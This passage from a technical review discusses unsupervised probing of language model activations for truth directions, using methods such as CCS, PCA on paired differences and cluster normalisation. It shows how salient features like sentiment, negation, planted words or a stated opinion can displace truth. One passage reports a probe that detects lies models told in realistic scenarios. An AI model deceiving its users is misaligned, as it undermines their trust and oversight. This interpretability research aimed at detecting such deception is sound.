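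For example, suppose the probe has no offset, and the two members of a pair score 0.01 and 0.02 along one direction and 2 and −1.8 along another.

| Scores of the pair | Probabilities | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.5025 and 0.5050 | 0.00006 | 0.245 |
| 2 and −1.8 | 0.881 and 0.142 | 0.00051 | 0.014 |

The direction in the first row does better on the consistency term, although its two scores have the same sign and are almost equal. When activations hardly vary along a direction, all the probabilities are close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to roughly one regardless of the texts' content. The confidence term counteracts this by favouring directions with high variance, where opposite scores are informative. Probes trained with that term alone therefore resembled the first principal component.

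High variance misleads the probe when another concept is more salient than truth, so Schouten and Bloem concluded that CCS should search for *relative* contrast consistency, in which the sum of the two scores is small compared with the scores themselves.

### Relative contrast as an eigenproblem

That criterion has a solution without gradient descent. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be matrices whose rows are the centred activations of the two versions, let D = X⁺ − X⁻ be their differences, and let X contain all the rows of both. PCA on paired differences uses the leading eigenvector of DᵀD. The subtractive version of the new method uses the leading eigenvector of

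DᵀD − XᵀX = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺).

Along a direction w, the result is proportional to −2 Cov(A, B), where A and B are the scores of the two versions.

The version that divides solves

DᵀD w = μ XᵀX w.

If A and B have equal variance, the eigenvalue μ equals 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. It is 0 for a feature that both members of the pair share, 1 for a feature that varies independently in each, and 2 for one that always reverses. The size of the feature no longer affects μ. Schouten and Bloem also tried minimising the variance of the sums X⁺ + X⁻ instead of maximising that of the differences. This gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order, because the two matrices differ only in the sign of the covariance terms.

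On the city statements at the full stop, both versions scored 99%. They give the same result on every run, whereas CCS's results depend on its starting point. Across 30 runs, CCS scored between 49% and 90% on SNLI at the answer token, and between 48% and 94% on EntailmentBank at the full stop. The subtractive version scored 82% and 89% in these two cases, well above CCS's worst runs and somewhat below its best.

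The two versions scored only 47% to 58% on COPA and RTE at both tokens, so high variance can't be the only obstacle in these datasets.

### Why COPA failed

Each COPA item gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the two members of a contrast pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". At the answer token, the best of the 30 CCS runs reached 68% while the median was 55%, so the activations probably contain some information about plausibility that most runs miss.

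Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme scores along the first eigenvector of the subtractive method.

| Event | Option with the high score | Option with the low score |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist conducted an experiment. | She fabricated her data. (3.9) | She validated her theory. (−2.9) |
| The woman filed a restraining order against the man. | The man stalked her. (3.3) | The man called her. (−2.5) |
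| The shirt shrunk. | I poured bleach on it. (1.7) | I put it in the dryer. (−2.2) |

The unhappy options score high whether they are plausible, like stalking as the reason for a restraining order, or implausible, like bleach as the reason for a shrunken shirt. For the event "I pushed the gas pedal", whose options differ little in sentiment, both scores were close to zero. The evidence that the direction tracks sentiment comes from inspecting examples like these, and the researchers didn't measure how accurately it predicts sentiment.

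The second eigenvector predicted the labelled answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. The second principal component of the paired differences reached 71%. Plausibility therefore ranks second by both criteria, as expected when sentiment also reverses within many pairs.

### A warning in the eigenvalues

COPA's eigenvalues give a hint of this problem without labels. In the earlier invented example of truth, sentiment and topic, the subtractive method gives each feature the value −2 Cov(A, B). Truth gets 8 and topic gets −50. Sentiment gets −18 if both versions share it, 0 if it varies independently, and 18 if it is opposite in the two versions. A positive value means the feature tends to reverse within pairs. A dataset builder would hope for one large positive value, since two of similar size suggest that the pairs vary in two concepts.

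Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest eigenvalues for each dataset. For Amazon reviews, the first is clearly larger than the rest. The eigenvalues for COPA are flatter, with two that stand out, and those for SNLI decrease even more gradually. CCS was unreliable on the same datasets where the eigenvalues are flat. At the answer token, its accuracy had a standard deviation across starting points of about 14 percentage points on SNLI, 10 on EntailmentBank, and 6 each on COPA and RTE. On the other five datasets, the standard deviation was zero after rounding.

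This test needs no labels, so it is useful to anyone applying an unlabelled direction to new data. A flat list of eigenvalues is a reason to distrust the leading direction, or at least to read the examples at the extremes of the first few directions. A single dominant eigenvalue is weaker evidence for trusting the leading direction. If the plausible option in every COPA item were also the pleasant one, sentiment and plausibility would share one eigenvector, and one eigenvalue would still dominate.

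### Truth, polarity and the claim before negation

Affirmative factual statements have this kind of hidden overlap, as the negated city statements showed. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why classifiers trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They call whether a statement is affirmative or negated its *polarity*, and they approximated each activation in dataset i by

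μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μᵢ is the average activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The product τp is +1 if the claim would be true without any "not" and −1 if it would be false. It doesn't indicate whether the sentence contains "not", as the name "polarity-sensitive" might suggest.

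| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Claim before negation (τp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan. | − | + | − |
| Paris is not in Japan. | + | − | − |
| Paris is not in France. | − | − | + |

For affirmative statements, the direction from false to true is t_G + t_P, and for negated ones it is t_G − t_P. If the two vectors are perpendicular, a negated statement's score on the affirmative direction is

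τ(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

apart from a constant. With equally long vectors this is zero for true and false statements alike, so the classifier fails completely. If t_P is longer, the classifier gets the negated statements backwards.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares from labelled statements on six topics and their negations. They used layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where true and false statements were furthest apart. On topics left out of the fit, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. t_G also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German. A classifier built on these results was 94% accurate, both on factual statements and on lies that models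 told in realistic scenarios.

Schouten and Bloem recovered a similar structure without truth labels. They wrote four versions of each city statement, like those in the table, formed all six pairs among them, and applied the subtractive method. The first eigenvector separated true from false statements, the second tracked whether the claim was true before negation, and the third tracked polarity. Bürger and colleagues had found only two directions because they kept affirmative and negated statements in separate datasets and fitted an average to each, so μᵢ absorbed the constant effect of "not". The subtractive method always returns perpendicular eigenvectors, so the fact that the three directions are perpendicular isn't a finding about the model.

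### How the ranking changes through the model

The studies discussed so far each examined one layer or a few. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained labelled probes at every layer of four models, and they report results mainly for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative city statements separated true from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

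The researchers then measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explained.

| Layer | General truth (t_G) | Polarity-sensitive truth (t_P) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers | larger | declining |

Substituting these shares for a² and b² in the cosine formula gives about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. This agrees with the reversed classifications in early layers and with the perpendicular directions that Marks and Tegmark saw at layer 12 of another model. Poulis and colleagues describe the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth. They also write that the early probes primarily capture sentence polarity. But polarity alone couldn't separate true from false affirmative statements, so their results fit better with probes that capture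 whether the claim was true before negation.

Even probes trained with labels separated true from false well only in later layers when the statements were equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", or required counting how many of five cities lie in a country. In earlier layers there is no truth direction for PCA to find, whatever the dataset.

These studies used labels to find t_G and t_P. Vicidomini asked which of them comes first without labels, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. He mixed affirmative pairs with negated pairs and computed the leading direction of their differences, which had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. The formula from the negated city statements predicts this. In the same model, the affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, t_P contributed about 2.4 times as much variance as t_G.

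Vicidomini presents the result as a recovery of the polarity direction from unlabelled data. For someone looking for truth, the first component fails because it captures polarity instead. When the data contained only affirmative statements, the leading direction reached an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. Adding negated statements helps a supervised probe, because it must use what the two kinds have in common to fit the labels. For PCA, the same addition can move truth from an apparent first place to second, which reveals that the earlier first component was a mixture. The result comes from one small model, and t_G might well come first in a larger model or a later layer.

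The mix of topics in a dataset also matters. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.989 for a supervised probe. On CounterFact, a harder dataset, the two scored 0.792 and 0.854. When CounterFact was mixed with TruthfulQA, another harder dataset, the direction scored 0.638 and the probe 0.841. He infers that the truth direction differs between kinds of facts, so a single direction for a mixed dataset fits none of them well.

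Negation can also serve as a check on a direction whose labels are harder to define than those of geography. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models. Some pairs differ by the word "not". Others express opposing views independently, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Every statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so the probe gives four probabilities per pair. The *contradiction index* is

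p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No).

The index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. With probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, the index is 0.17. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the index is 0.5.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which should make no difference to a probe that responds only to the presence of an extra token. Scores got worse only in models whose representations had consistently separated harmful from safe statements, which suggests that the probes in those models depended on the meaning of the negation. The control doesn't establish that the probes track truth, because the safe statement in each pair is also the kinder one, so a probe that tracked hostility would also respond to "not".

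## Experiments that plant a distracting feature

Schouten and Bloem identified sentiment as the competing concept in COPA by reading the items with the most extreme scores. Researchers often have no better option with an existing dataset, because nobody has labelled the competing concept. They can avoid this problem by adding a competing concept themselves. They keep the dataset's items and labels, add a *planted feature* to each text at random so that it is unrelated to the label, and look for a direction without using labels, as before. They then score the direction separately against the original labels and the planted feature.

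Suppose that half of a set of film reviews are favourable and that a coin toss decides whether "Banana" or "Shed" follows each one. Count "Banana" as a vote for "favourable". The word then agrees with the review in about half of the cases. In those cases a classifier gets both right or both wrong, and in the remaining cases it gets exactly one of them right. If a is the classifier's accuracy where word and review agree, its accuracy on the reviews and its accuracy on the words add up to

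a + ½,

which is at most 150%. A direction that follows the word perfectly must therefore score 50% on the reviews. A mixture of the two can reach 75% on both, and two scores near 50% suggest that the direction follows something else.

Farquhar and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind on three language models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (which Burns and colleagues had also used) and T5-FLAN-XXL (T5-11B with further training to follow instructions). The texts came from IMDb film reviews, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (short texts to sort by topic). The researchers compared PCA on paired differences, CCS, and k-means, which splits the paired differences into two clusters.

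Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run. The seed matters most for CCS, whose probe starts from random weights. Burns and colleagues had reported only the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues used logistic regression with labels as their upper reference point, but they measured its accuracy on its training data, so it is an optimistic ceiling.

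### "Banana" and "Shed"

In the first experiment, each contrast pair consists of two copies of a film review, one followed by the claim that its sentiment is "positive" and the other by the claim that it is "negative". The researchers appended "Banana" to both texts in half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half.

All three methods classified the reviews' sentiment well from Chinchilla's activations, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the extra word was added. PCA and k-means then scored highly on the planted word instead. CCS gave mixed results, with a substantial number of its 50 runs identifying the word with 100% accuracy. Chinchilla evidently still represented sentiment, because the pairs still separated by sentiment in a plot of the first three principal components, though less clearly than by word.

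The researchers always read activations from the last token, so the extra word also changed that token from "positive" or "negative" to "Banana" or "Shed". Schouten and Bloem's results for the full stop show that moving by one token can change the first component. Adding "Banana" to every review would show how much of the drop comes from the new position. But position alone can't explain the high scores on the planted word.

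The unsupervised methods didn't always find the planted word. On DBpedia, the correct topic lay along the first component of Chinchilla's paired differences and the planted word along the second, so PCA and k-means still classified the topics well. CCS found the topic in some runs and the word in others. T5-11B's results on film reviews and BoolQ resembled Chinchilla's, with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, the unsupervised methods were near chance for T5-11B even without a planted word, although logistic regression solved the task. The planted word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, but some CCS runs still found it.

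### A character's opinion

Real datasets rarely have an unrelated word such as "Banana" at the end of half their texts, so the second experiment plants a more natural feature. In the prompt, Alice is an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, and everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. The review is followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt ends with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two answers.

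On Chinchilla's film reviews, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. CCS no longer gave two kinds of result. The researchers found the same problem at every layer of Chinchilla they examined, and a similar pattern on the other two datasets and in T5-11B.

One sentence stating Alice's opinion was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but not in T5-FLAN-XXL. The researchers therefore varied the number of such sentences from zero to seven, with additions such as "She says it's clearly positive", and T5-FLAN-XXL eventually showed the same pattern. This would happen if each repetition increased the competing concept's variance until it exceeded the target's. Canavan and colleagues later found that more salient additions to mathematics solutions do more damage.

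It is debatable whether the methods made a mistake here. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so a good predictor of text should predict that the final answer will match hers. A direction that represents the text's likely answer would therefore match Alice's answer, but it would still be the wrong direction for someone who wants to know about the film review.

Farquhar and colleagues give a more basic caveat that the direction may only register whether two words in the prompt match, rather than anyone's opinion. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the version that ends in "positive" repeats her word and the version that ends in "negative" doesn't. If she thinks it is negative, the reverse holds. The sign of the paired difference along a "same word" direction therefore predicts Alice's opinion perfectly. One could test this explanation by stating Alice's view in other words,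 such as "Alice loved it".

### An opinion that the prompt only implies

The third experiment avoids the matching words. The prompt shows Alice choosing between two topics for each of three short texts from DBpedia, and then gives a fourth text. She answers all three examples correctly in the ordinary version, but in the modified version she is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about a company. The prompt does not include her answer to the fourth text, but a reader can infer it.

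Half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that predicts Alice's answers gets all of these wrong and all the others right, so its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. To tell the two apart, the researchers chose each probe's sign using only the texts about other topics. An accuracy near 0% on the company texts then indicates that the probe predicts Alice's answers.

For Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's opinion on texts about companies, while the probes as a group did well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on both kinds of text. The table summarises each method's results from the three Chinchilla experiments.

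| Planted feature | PCA and k-means | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" after film reviews | The word | The word in many runs |
| Alice's stated opinion of film reviews | Her opinion | Her opinion |
| Alice's implied opinion about companies | The correct topic | The correct topic or her answer, depending on the run |

The modified prompts, both those about companies and those about other topics, formed four clusters in a plot of the first three principal components for Chinchilla. These clusters could be divided by correct topic or by Alice's answer. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that PCA was also sensitive to the modification, even though its accuracy hardly changed. That worry is reasonable for other datasets, but PCA found the right concept on this one.

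The other two models gave different results. With or without Alice's bias, the probes for T5-11B mostly learned whether a text was about a company, and they did poorly on the other thirteen topics. The probes for T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate in every condition. That model's first component separated the correct choices, but the data also grouped by whether the topic was a company. The researchers thought it was partly luck that the correct choice came first.

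Despite such differences, CCS and PCA usually make similar predictions. Two independent classifiers with accuracies a and b agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the items, which is 68% if both are 80% accurate. Farquhar and colleagues found more agreement than this formula gives in every case they checked, and inferred that the consistency term in CCS has little effect. But two quite different methods may also agree more often than the formula gives, simply because some items are easier than others.

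### How a shared word survives subtraction

The "Banana" result is puzzling because both texts in a pair end in the same word. If "Banana" shifts both activations by the same amount, the shift cancels in the difference, as the topic of a question did in the earlier example. The difference then contains no information about which word the texts end in.

The explanation is that the model may also represent a combination of the word and the answer. The *exclusive-or* of two properties is true when exactly one of them is true. We can write the answer as +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the word as +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Their product is then +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, so it contains the same information as the exclusive-or.

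| End of the text | Answer | Word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Subtracting the "negative" version from the "positive" version gives 0 for the word, 2 for the answer, and for the product, +2 in the "Banana" pairs and −2 in the "Shed" pairs. Centring removes the answer's contribution, which is the same in every pair, but does not change the product's, which averages zero. If the model has a direction for the product, the paired differences therefore separate by planted word.

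The combination doesn't need its own axis. Suppose changing "negative" to "positive" moves the activation by (5, 1) before "Banana" and (5, −1) before "Shed". Subtracting the average movement, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which again identify the word. Any systematic effect of the planted word on how the model represents the answer will have the same result.

Doing more subtraction of the same kind isn't a safe remedy, because truth is itself a combination, as it was for the questions about cats. Truth is related to the review in the same way that the product is related to the planted word, so the CCS loss doesn't favour either.

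### How common are such combinations?

The explanation requires language models to represent combinations of features that they have no obvious use for. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, had suggested that a model with directions for two features might commonly have a direction for their exclusive-or too, though he didn't expect this for every pair. Marks, who had co-written *The Geometry of Truth*, found the idea absurd and ran experiments to refute it, as he describes in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024).

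Marks used the statements about cities and their negations from his earlier work. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Then he trained labelled probes on the activations of Llama 2 13B at the final full stop. In every case he checked, a probe could predict the exclusive-or of two features, such as the name and the presence of "not", with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. He conceded that "Rohin was right and I was wrong".

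In a variation that closely resembles the preparation for CCS, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the affirmative ones. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" and the name. The explanation of the "Banana" result requires this pattern, although Marks tested a different model on different text.

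Marks had two reasons for his initial disbelief. First, N features have about 2ᴺ combinations, far too many for a model to represent them all. Second, directions for these combinations should make ordinary probes generalize poorly. If every training statement begins with "Alice:", truth and the exclusive-or of truth and name predict the labels equally well, and a probe that relies on both equally should fail on statements that begin with "Bob:". Yet Marks's truth probes worked well on statements that began with the other name.

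Differences in salience can resolve the second problem. The geometry is the same as for affirmative and negated statements, so a difference-of-means direction computed from the "Alice:" statements ranks the "Bob:" statements correctly as long as truth moves the activations further than the combination of truth and name does. Marks's plots are consistent with such combinations having weak effects on the activations. The presence of "not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while the exclusive-or of the two was visible only from the sixth component onwards.

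Pairing removes the planted word, and centring removes the answer, however strong they are in single texts. The remaining variation comes mostly from combinations of the answer with other features, and truth is one of these combinations. A weak combination can therefore be the first principal component of the paired differences, even if it would never be the first component in an ordinary PCA.

Why a model would have such directions at all is less clear. If a and b are 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, then

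a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

A model with a direction for "and" therefore makes the exclusive-or linearly readable without computing it separately. Marks favoured a version of this idea in which a probe pools weak signals from many features that happen to correlate with "and". After repeating the experiment with the model's weights shuffled, he concluded that the network's size alone doesn't explain the combinations. A commenter called this a poor test because a shuffled network lacks the general representations that training produces. In the same discussion, a co-author of Farquhar's argued that some combinations may be useful, because a model that reads "not" has to reverse the truth of what follows. Neither could name a use for the exclusive-or of "true" and "banana".

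*Compressed Computation* (2025) supports the first explanation with a small artificial network that computes "and" for pairs of inputs. A linear readout of its neurons can also recover the exclusive-or, but the weight vector for this readout is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input. Training methods that penalise large weights would therefore favour the single feature. This preference explains why ordinary supervised probes often generalise, but it does not help once subtraction has removed the single features.

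A commenter tried to repeat Marks's result on another model, with less success. They put names in front of Amazon reviews and got over 90% accuracy for the name and for the sentiment, but at most 75% for the exclusive-or of the two. A probe can reach 75% by computing "or" instead, which differs from the exclusive-or only when both properties are present. The result, which the commenter presented as preliminary, suggests that the combinations vary in strength between models or between pairs of features.

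### Normalising within clusters

If the planted word survives because its effect averages out over the whole dataset, one can subtract a separate average for each word. This would normally require knowing about the word, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) proposes a way to do it without that knowledge.

The researchers average the two activations in each contrast pair. The answers "positive" and "negative" have opposite effects, which largely cancel in the average, as does the effect of the text's truth. The planted word affects both activations in the same way, so its effect remains. The researchers then cluster the averages with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters automatically. Within each cluster, they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, separately for the "positive" and "negative" versions,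 before applying PCA or CCS as usual.

In a simple example, the first number of each paired difference comes from the combination of word and answer, and the second comes from truth. The last column shows each difference after subtracting the average difference for pairs with the same word, "Banana" or "Shed".

| Review | Word | Difference | After subtraction by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | (6, 2) | (0, 2) |
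| Unfavourable | Banana | (6, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Favourable | Shed | (−6, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | (−6, −2) | (0, −2) |

Before the subtraction, the word contributes a variance of 36 and truth a variance of 4, so the first principal component tracks the word. The subtraction removes the word's variance and leaves only the variance from truth.

Whether the method works depends on what the clusters represent. A review's sentiment is also the same in both texts of a pair, so the algorithm could group the pairs by sentiment instead. In the first group, the differences would then be (6, 2) and (−6, 2), and subtracting their average would remove the part due to truth and leave the part due to the word. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the averages contain no information related to knowledge. They write that this seems to hold in practice but may need further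 investigation.

They tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla, and fitted each method 50 times. They trained on 70% of the film reviews and tested on the rest. They used the ordinary subtraction on the test set because they wanted a direction that also works on data without the same clusters. The table gives the average accuracy on sentiment.

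| Method | Random words, ordinary | Random words, by cluster | Stated opinion, ordinary | Stated opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on paired differences | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

With random words as the distracting feature, cluster normalisation raised PCA's performance from chance to about 70% of the way to the supervised probe's. In the plots, the first principal component separated the planted words before normalisation and the sentiments afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment at four layers in five more models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, and normalisation usually helped.

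With Alice's stated opinion, CCS's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points but PCA's hardly changed. CCS reached 0.77 on the same normalised activations, so they contained a better direction than the one PCA found. Something other than sentiment presumably still had more variance, but it can't be identified from the accuracies.

### Weaker effects in smaller models

PCA's score of 0.68 without clustering also shows that Alice had less influence here than in Chinchilla. Laurito and colleagues report that her opinion affected only a few of the CCS probes for Mistral-7B, even though the average accuracy on sentiment was just 0.56. Many probes detected neither the sentiment nor the opinion, which the researchers could tell only because they scored both. In the other models, Alice's opinion was often a distraction, but a weaker one than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

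Laurito and colleagues failed to replicate the experiment with companies in all three models they tried. For Mistral-7B, PCA on paired differences classified 100% of the texts correctly when Alice was biased, both for companies and for other topics. A few CCS probes had near-chance accuracy, but none tracked Alice's answers.

The biased prompts changed what the models wrote. When Mistral-7B had to complete Alice's answer itself, its accuracy on companies fell from 0.96 to 0.39, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 0.97 to 0.17. The models' own answers therefore often followed Alice, while PCA on Mistral-7B's activations followed the correct topic. This is one of the more encouraging results for unsupervised methods, because Burns and colleagues designed them for cases like this, where a model's output differs from the correct answer that its activations still encode.

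Laurito and colleagues think the replication most likely failed because Mistral-7B is smaller than Chinchilla and doesn't represent Alice's bias as cleanly, but they didn't test a larger model. The models' changed answers show that they picked up the bias in some form, so it may instead be weak where the probes read it. The probes use activations from after the choice appears in the text, when the model no longer has to predict what Alice will choose.

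### Three wordings of one question

Farquhar and colleagues' last comparison uses three wordings of a prompt, without planting a competing concept. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions, and the task is to judge whether a given answer is true or false. The first wording is just the question. The second adds an instruction to take the question literally and avoid common myths. The third presents this instruction as one given to a Professor Smith, whose responses follow.

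For Chinchilla, the plain wording gave the lowest accuracy, especially with PCA and k-means, and its plot showed no clusters of true and false answers. The two longer wordings gave somewhat clearer clusters. Mentioning the professor made little difference, since the instruction worked without it. T5-11B's accuracy was mostly at chance with every wording, and the differences for T5-FLAN-XXL were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't depend on such instructions. But an instruction to avoid myths could also change what the model computes about an answer before any probe is applied.

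A supervised probe can help distinguish these possibilities, and Laurito and colleagues trained one for each wording. They used CommonClaim, a different collection of true and false statements, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. Their results on TruthfulQA varied too much for a clear conclusion. The table shows average accuracy for Mistral-7B on CommonClaim.

| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
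|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| PCA on paired differences | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| PCA after cluster normalisation | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CCS after cluster normalisation | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Cluster normalisation makes almost no difference. Laurito and colleagues explain this by the absence of a distracting feature, and suggest that the wording changes the quality of the knowledge feature, for example by making the model simulate a better-informed speaker. But the first row of the table shows that a probe trained with labels is equally accurate under all three wordings, so the plain wording doesn't seem to make the model less informed. A simpler explanation seems to be that it makes truth less salient, so PCA finds a worse direction. However, equal accuracies don't prove that the supervised probe uses the same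 direction each time.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) offers a similar explanation for differences between layers. It compares supervised and unsupervised probes on contrast pairs about the quality of chatbot answers, in models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Both kinds of probe did worse in the first half of a model's layers, but only the unsupervised probes' accuracy changed abruptly from one layer to another. The paper hypothesises that a supervised probe needs the judgement of quality to be present in the activations, while an unsupervised probe needs it to be the most salient difference within the pairs.

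## Datasets in which two labelled concepts compete

Few real datasets contain random words or invented experts, but some have two sets of labels for the same texts. For example, annotators may have marked both whether a politician's claim is accurate and whether it leans left or right. Suppose a direction matches the accuracy labels 50% of the time. From those labels alone, one can't tell whether it tracks political leaning, the length of the claim or nothing recognisable. If it also matches the political labels 90% of the time, it clearly tracks political leaning.

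When the two sets of labels correlate, overall accuracy can be misleading, as in the earlier example of truth and sentiment. Accuracy on the texts where the labels disagree is a better test. On those texts, an accuracy near zero for the target concept means that the direction follows the competing concept, and 50% means that it follows neither.

### The methods under comparison

Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods for finding truth without labels still work when another concept is more salient than truth, when nearly all the training examples have the same label, or when some questions have no correct answer. They assumed that a researcher has unlabelled examples of a difficult task, labelled examples of an easier one, and a language model trained only to predict text. The easier task used true and false number comparisons from Marks and Tegmark.

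| Method | Procedure | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compare the model's probabilities for the two possible answers | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | The same, after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | The same, after examples with the model's own earlier answers, over several rounds | None |
| Random probe | Score the pairs along a random direction | Sign |
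| PCA on paired differences, CCS | As in earlier studies | Sign |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Train a probe on the number comparisons | Easy task |
| CCS with easy labels | Minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss and the loss on the number comparisons | Easy task |
| Ensembles | Combine the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | Sign or easy task |

As upper reference points, the researchers used a supervised probe and prompts with correctly labelled examples. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to study salience and imbalance in mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter version for questions without a correct answer, and both for a set of computer commands.

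### A professor, exclamation marks and tense

GSM8K is a collection of school math word problems. Canavan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, both written by language models. The prompt contains the two solutions and the statement that Response 1 is more correct than Response 2. One member of the contrast pair ends in "True" and the other in "False".

In one version, the prompt also includes a professor's answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. In a second version, one randomly chosen solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In a third, one randomly chosen solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present. Adding the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on the unmodified problems with the extra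 punctuation, and within 2 points with the changed tense.

The researchers hypothesise that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. But a feature's salience in a single text does not determine its effect on the probes, because pairing cancels the feature itself, as with "Banana" and "Shed", and leaves at most its combination with the final word. Representing whether the answer "True" agrees with the professor should help a model predict text much more than representing whether "True" favours the solution with more exclamation marks. Punctuation could therefore be conspicuous in each text and still interfere little with the probes.

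The prompting methods need a different explanation because they don't subtract activations. A professor's answer, unlike tense, is normally evidence about the right answer, and the model has no information showing that the researchers chose the professor's answer at random.

Cluster normalisation, which had helped against random words in earlier experiments, did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA when the professor was present.

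### Political leaning against accuracy

LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and an uncorrelated label for political stance. Canavan and colleagues wrote two prompts, one claiming that the statement is left-wing and the other that it is factually correct. A method that detects whether the claim in the prompt is true should separate the statements by stance with the first prompt and by correctness with the second.

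With the political prompt, every method agreed more with the stance labels, as intended. With the factual prompt, every method except the ensembles of principal components still agreed more with the stance labels. Even the probe trained on number comparisons did so, although its training data contained no politics and had correct labels.

Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, gave a similar result. Each prompt contained a claim that a comment was toxic or that it was sexually explicit. When the claim was about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

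The researchers again propose that the more salient concept prevails. For LIAR, there are at least two other possible explanations. A small model may lack the information to judge whether a politician's claim about, say, a state budget was correct, so truth would not seriously compete with political leaning. The model may also be more likely to represent one side's statements as true. A direction that tracks what the model represents as true would then correlate with political leaning, and the fault would lie in the model's representation of the truth rather than in the choice of direction.

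### Measuring salience separately

On the mathematics problems, Canavan and colleagues treat the damage done by the professor's opinion as evidence that the opinion is salient, and then use its salience to explain the damage. They present this explanation as a hypothesis. Testing it requires a measure of salience that doesn't depend on which concept the methods found.

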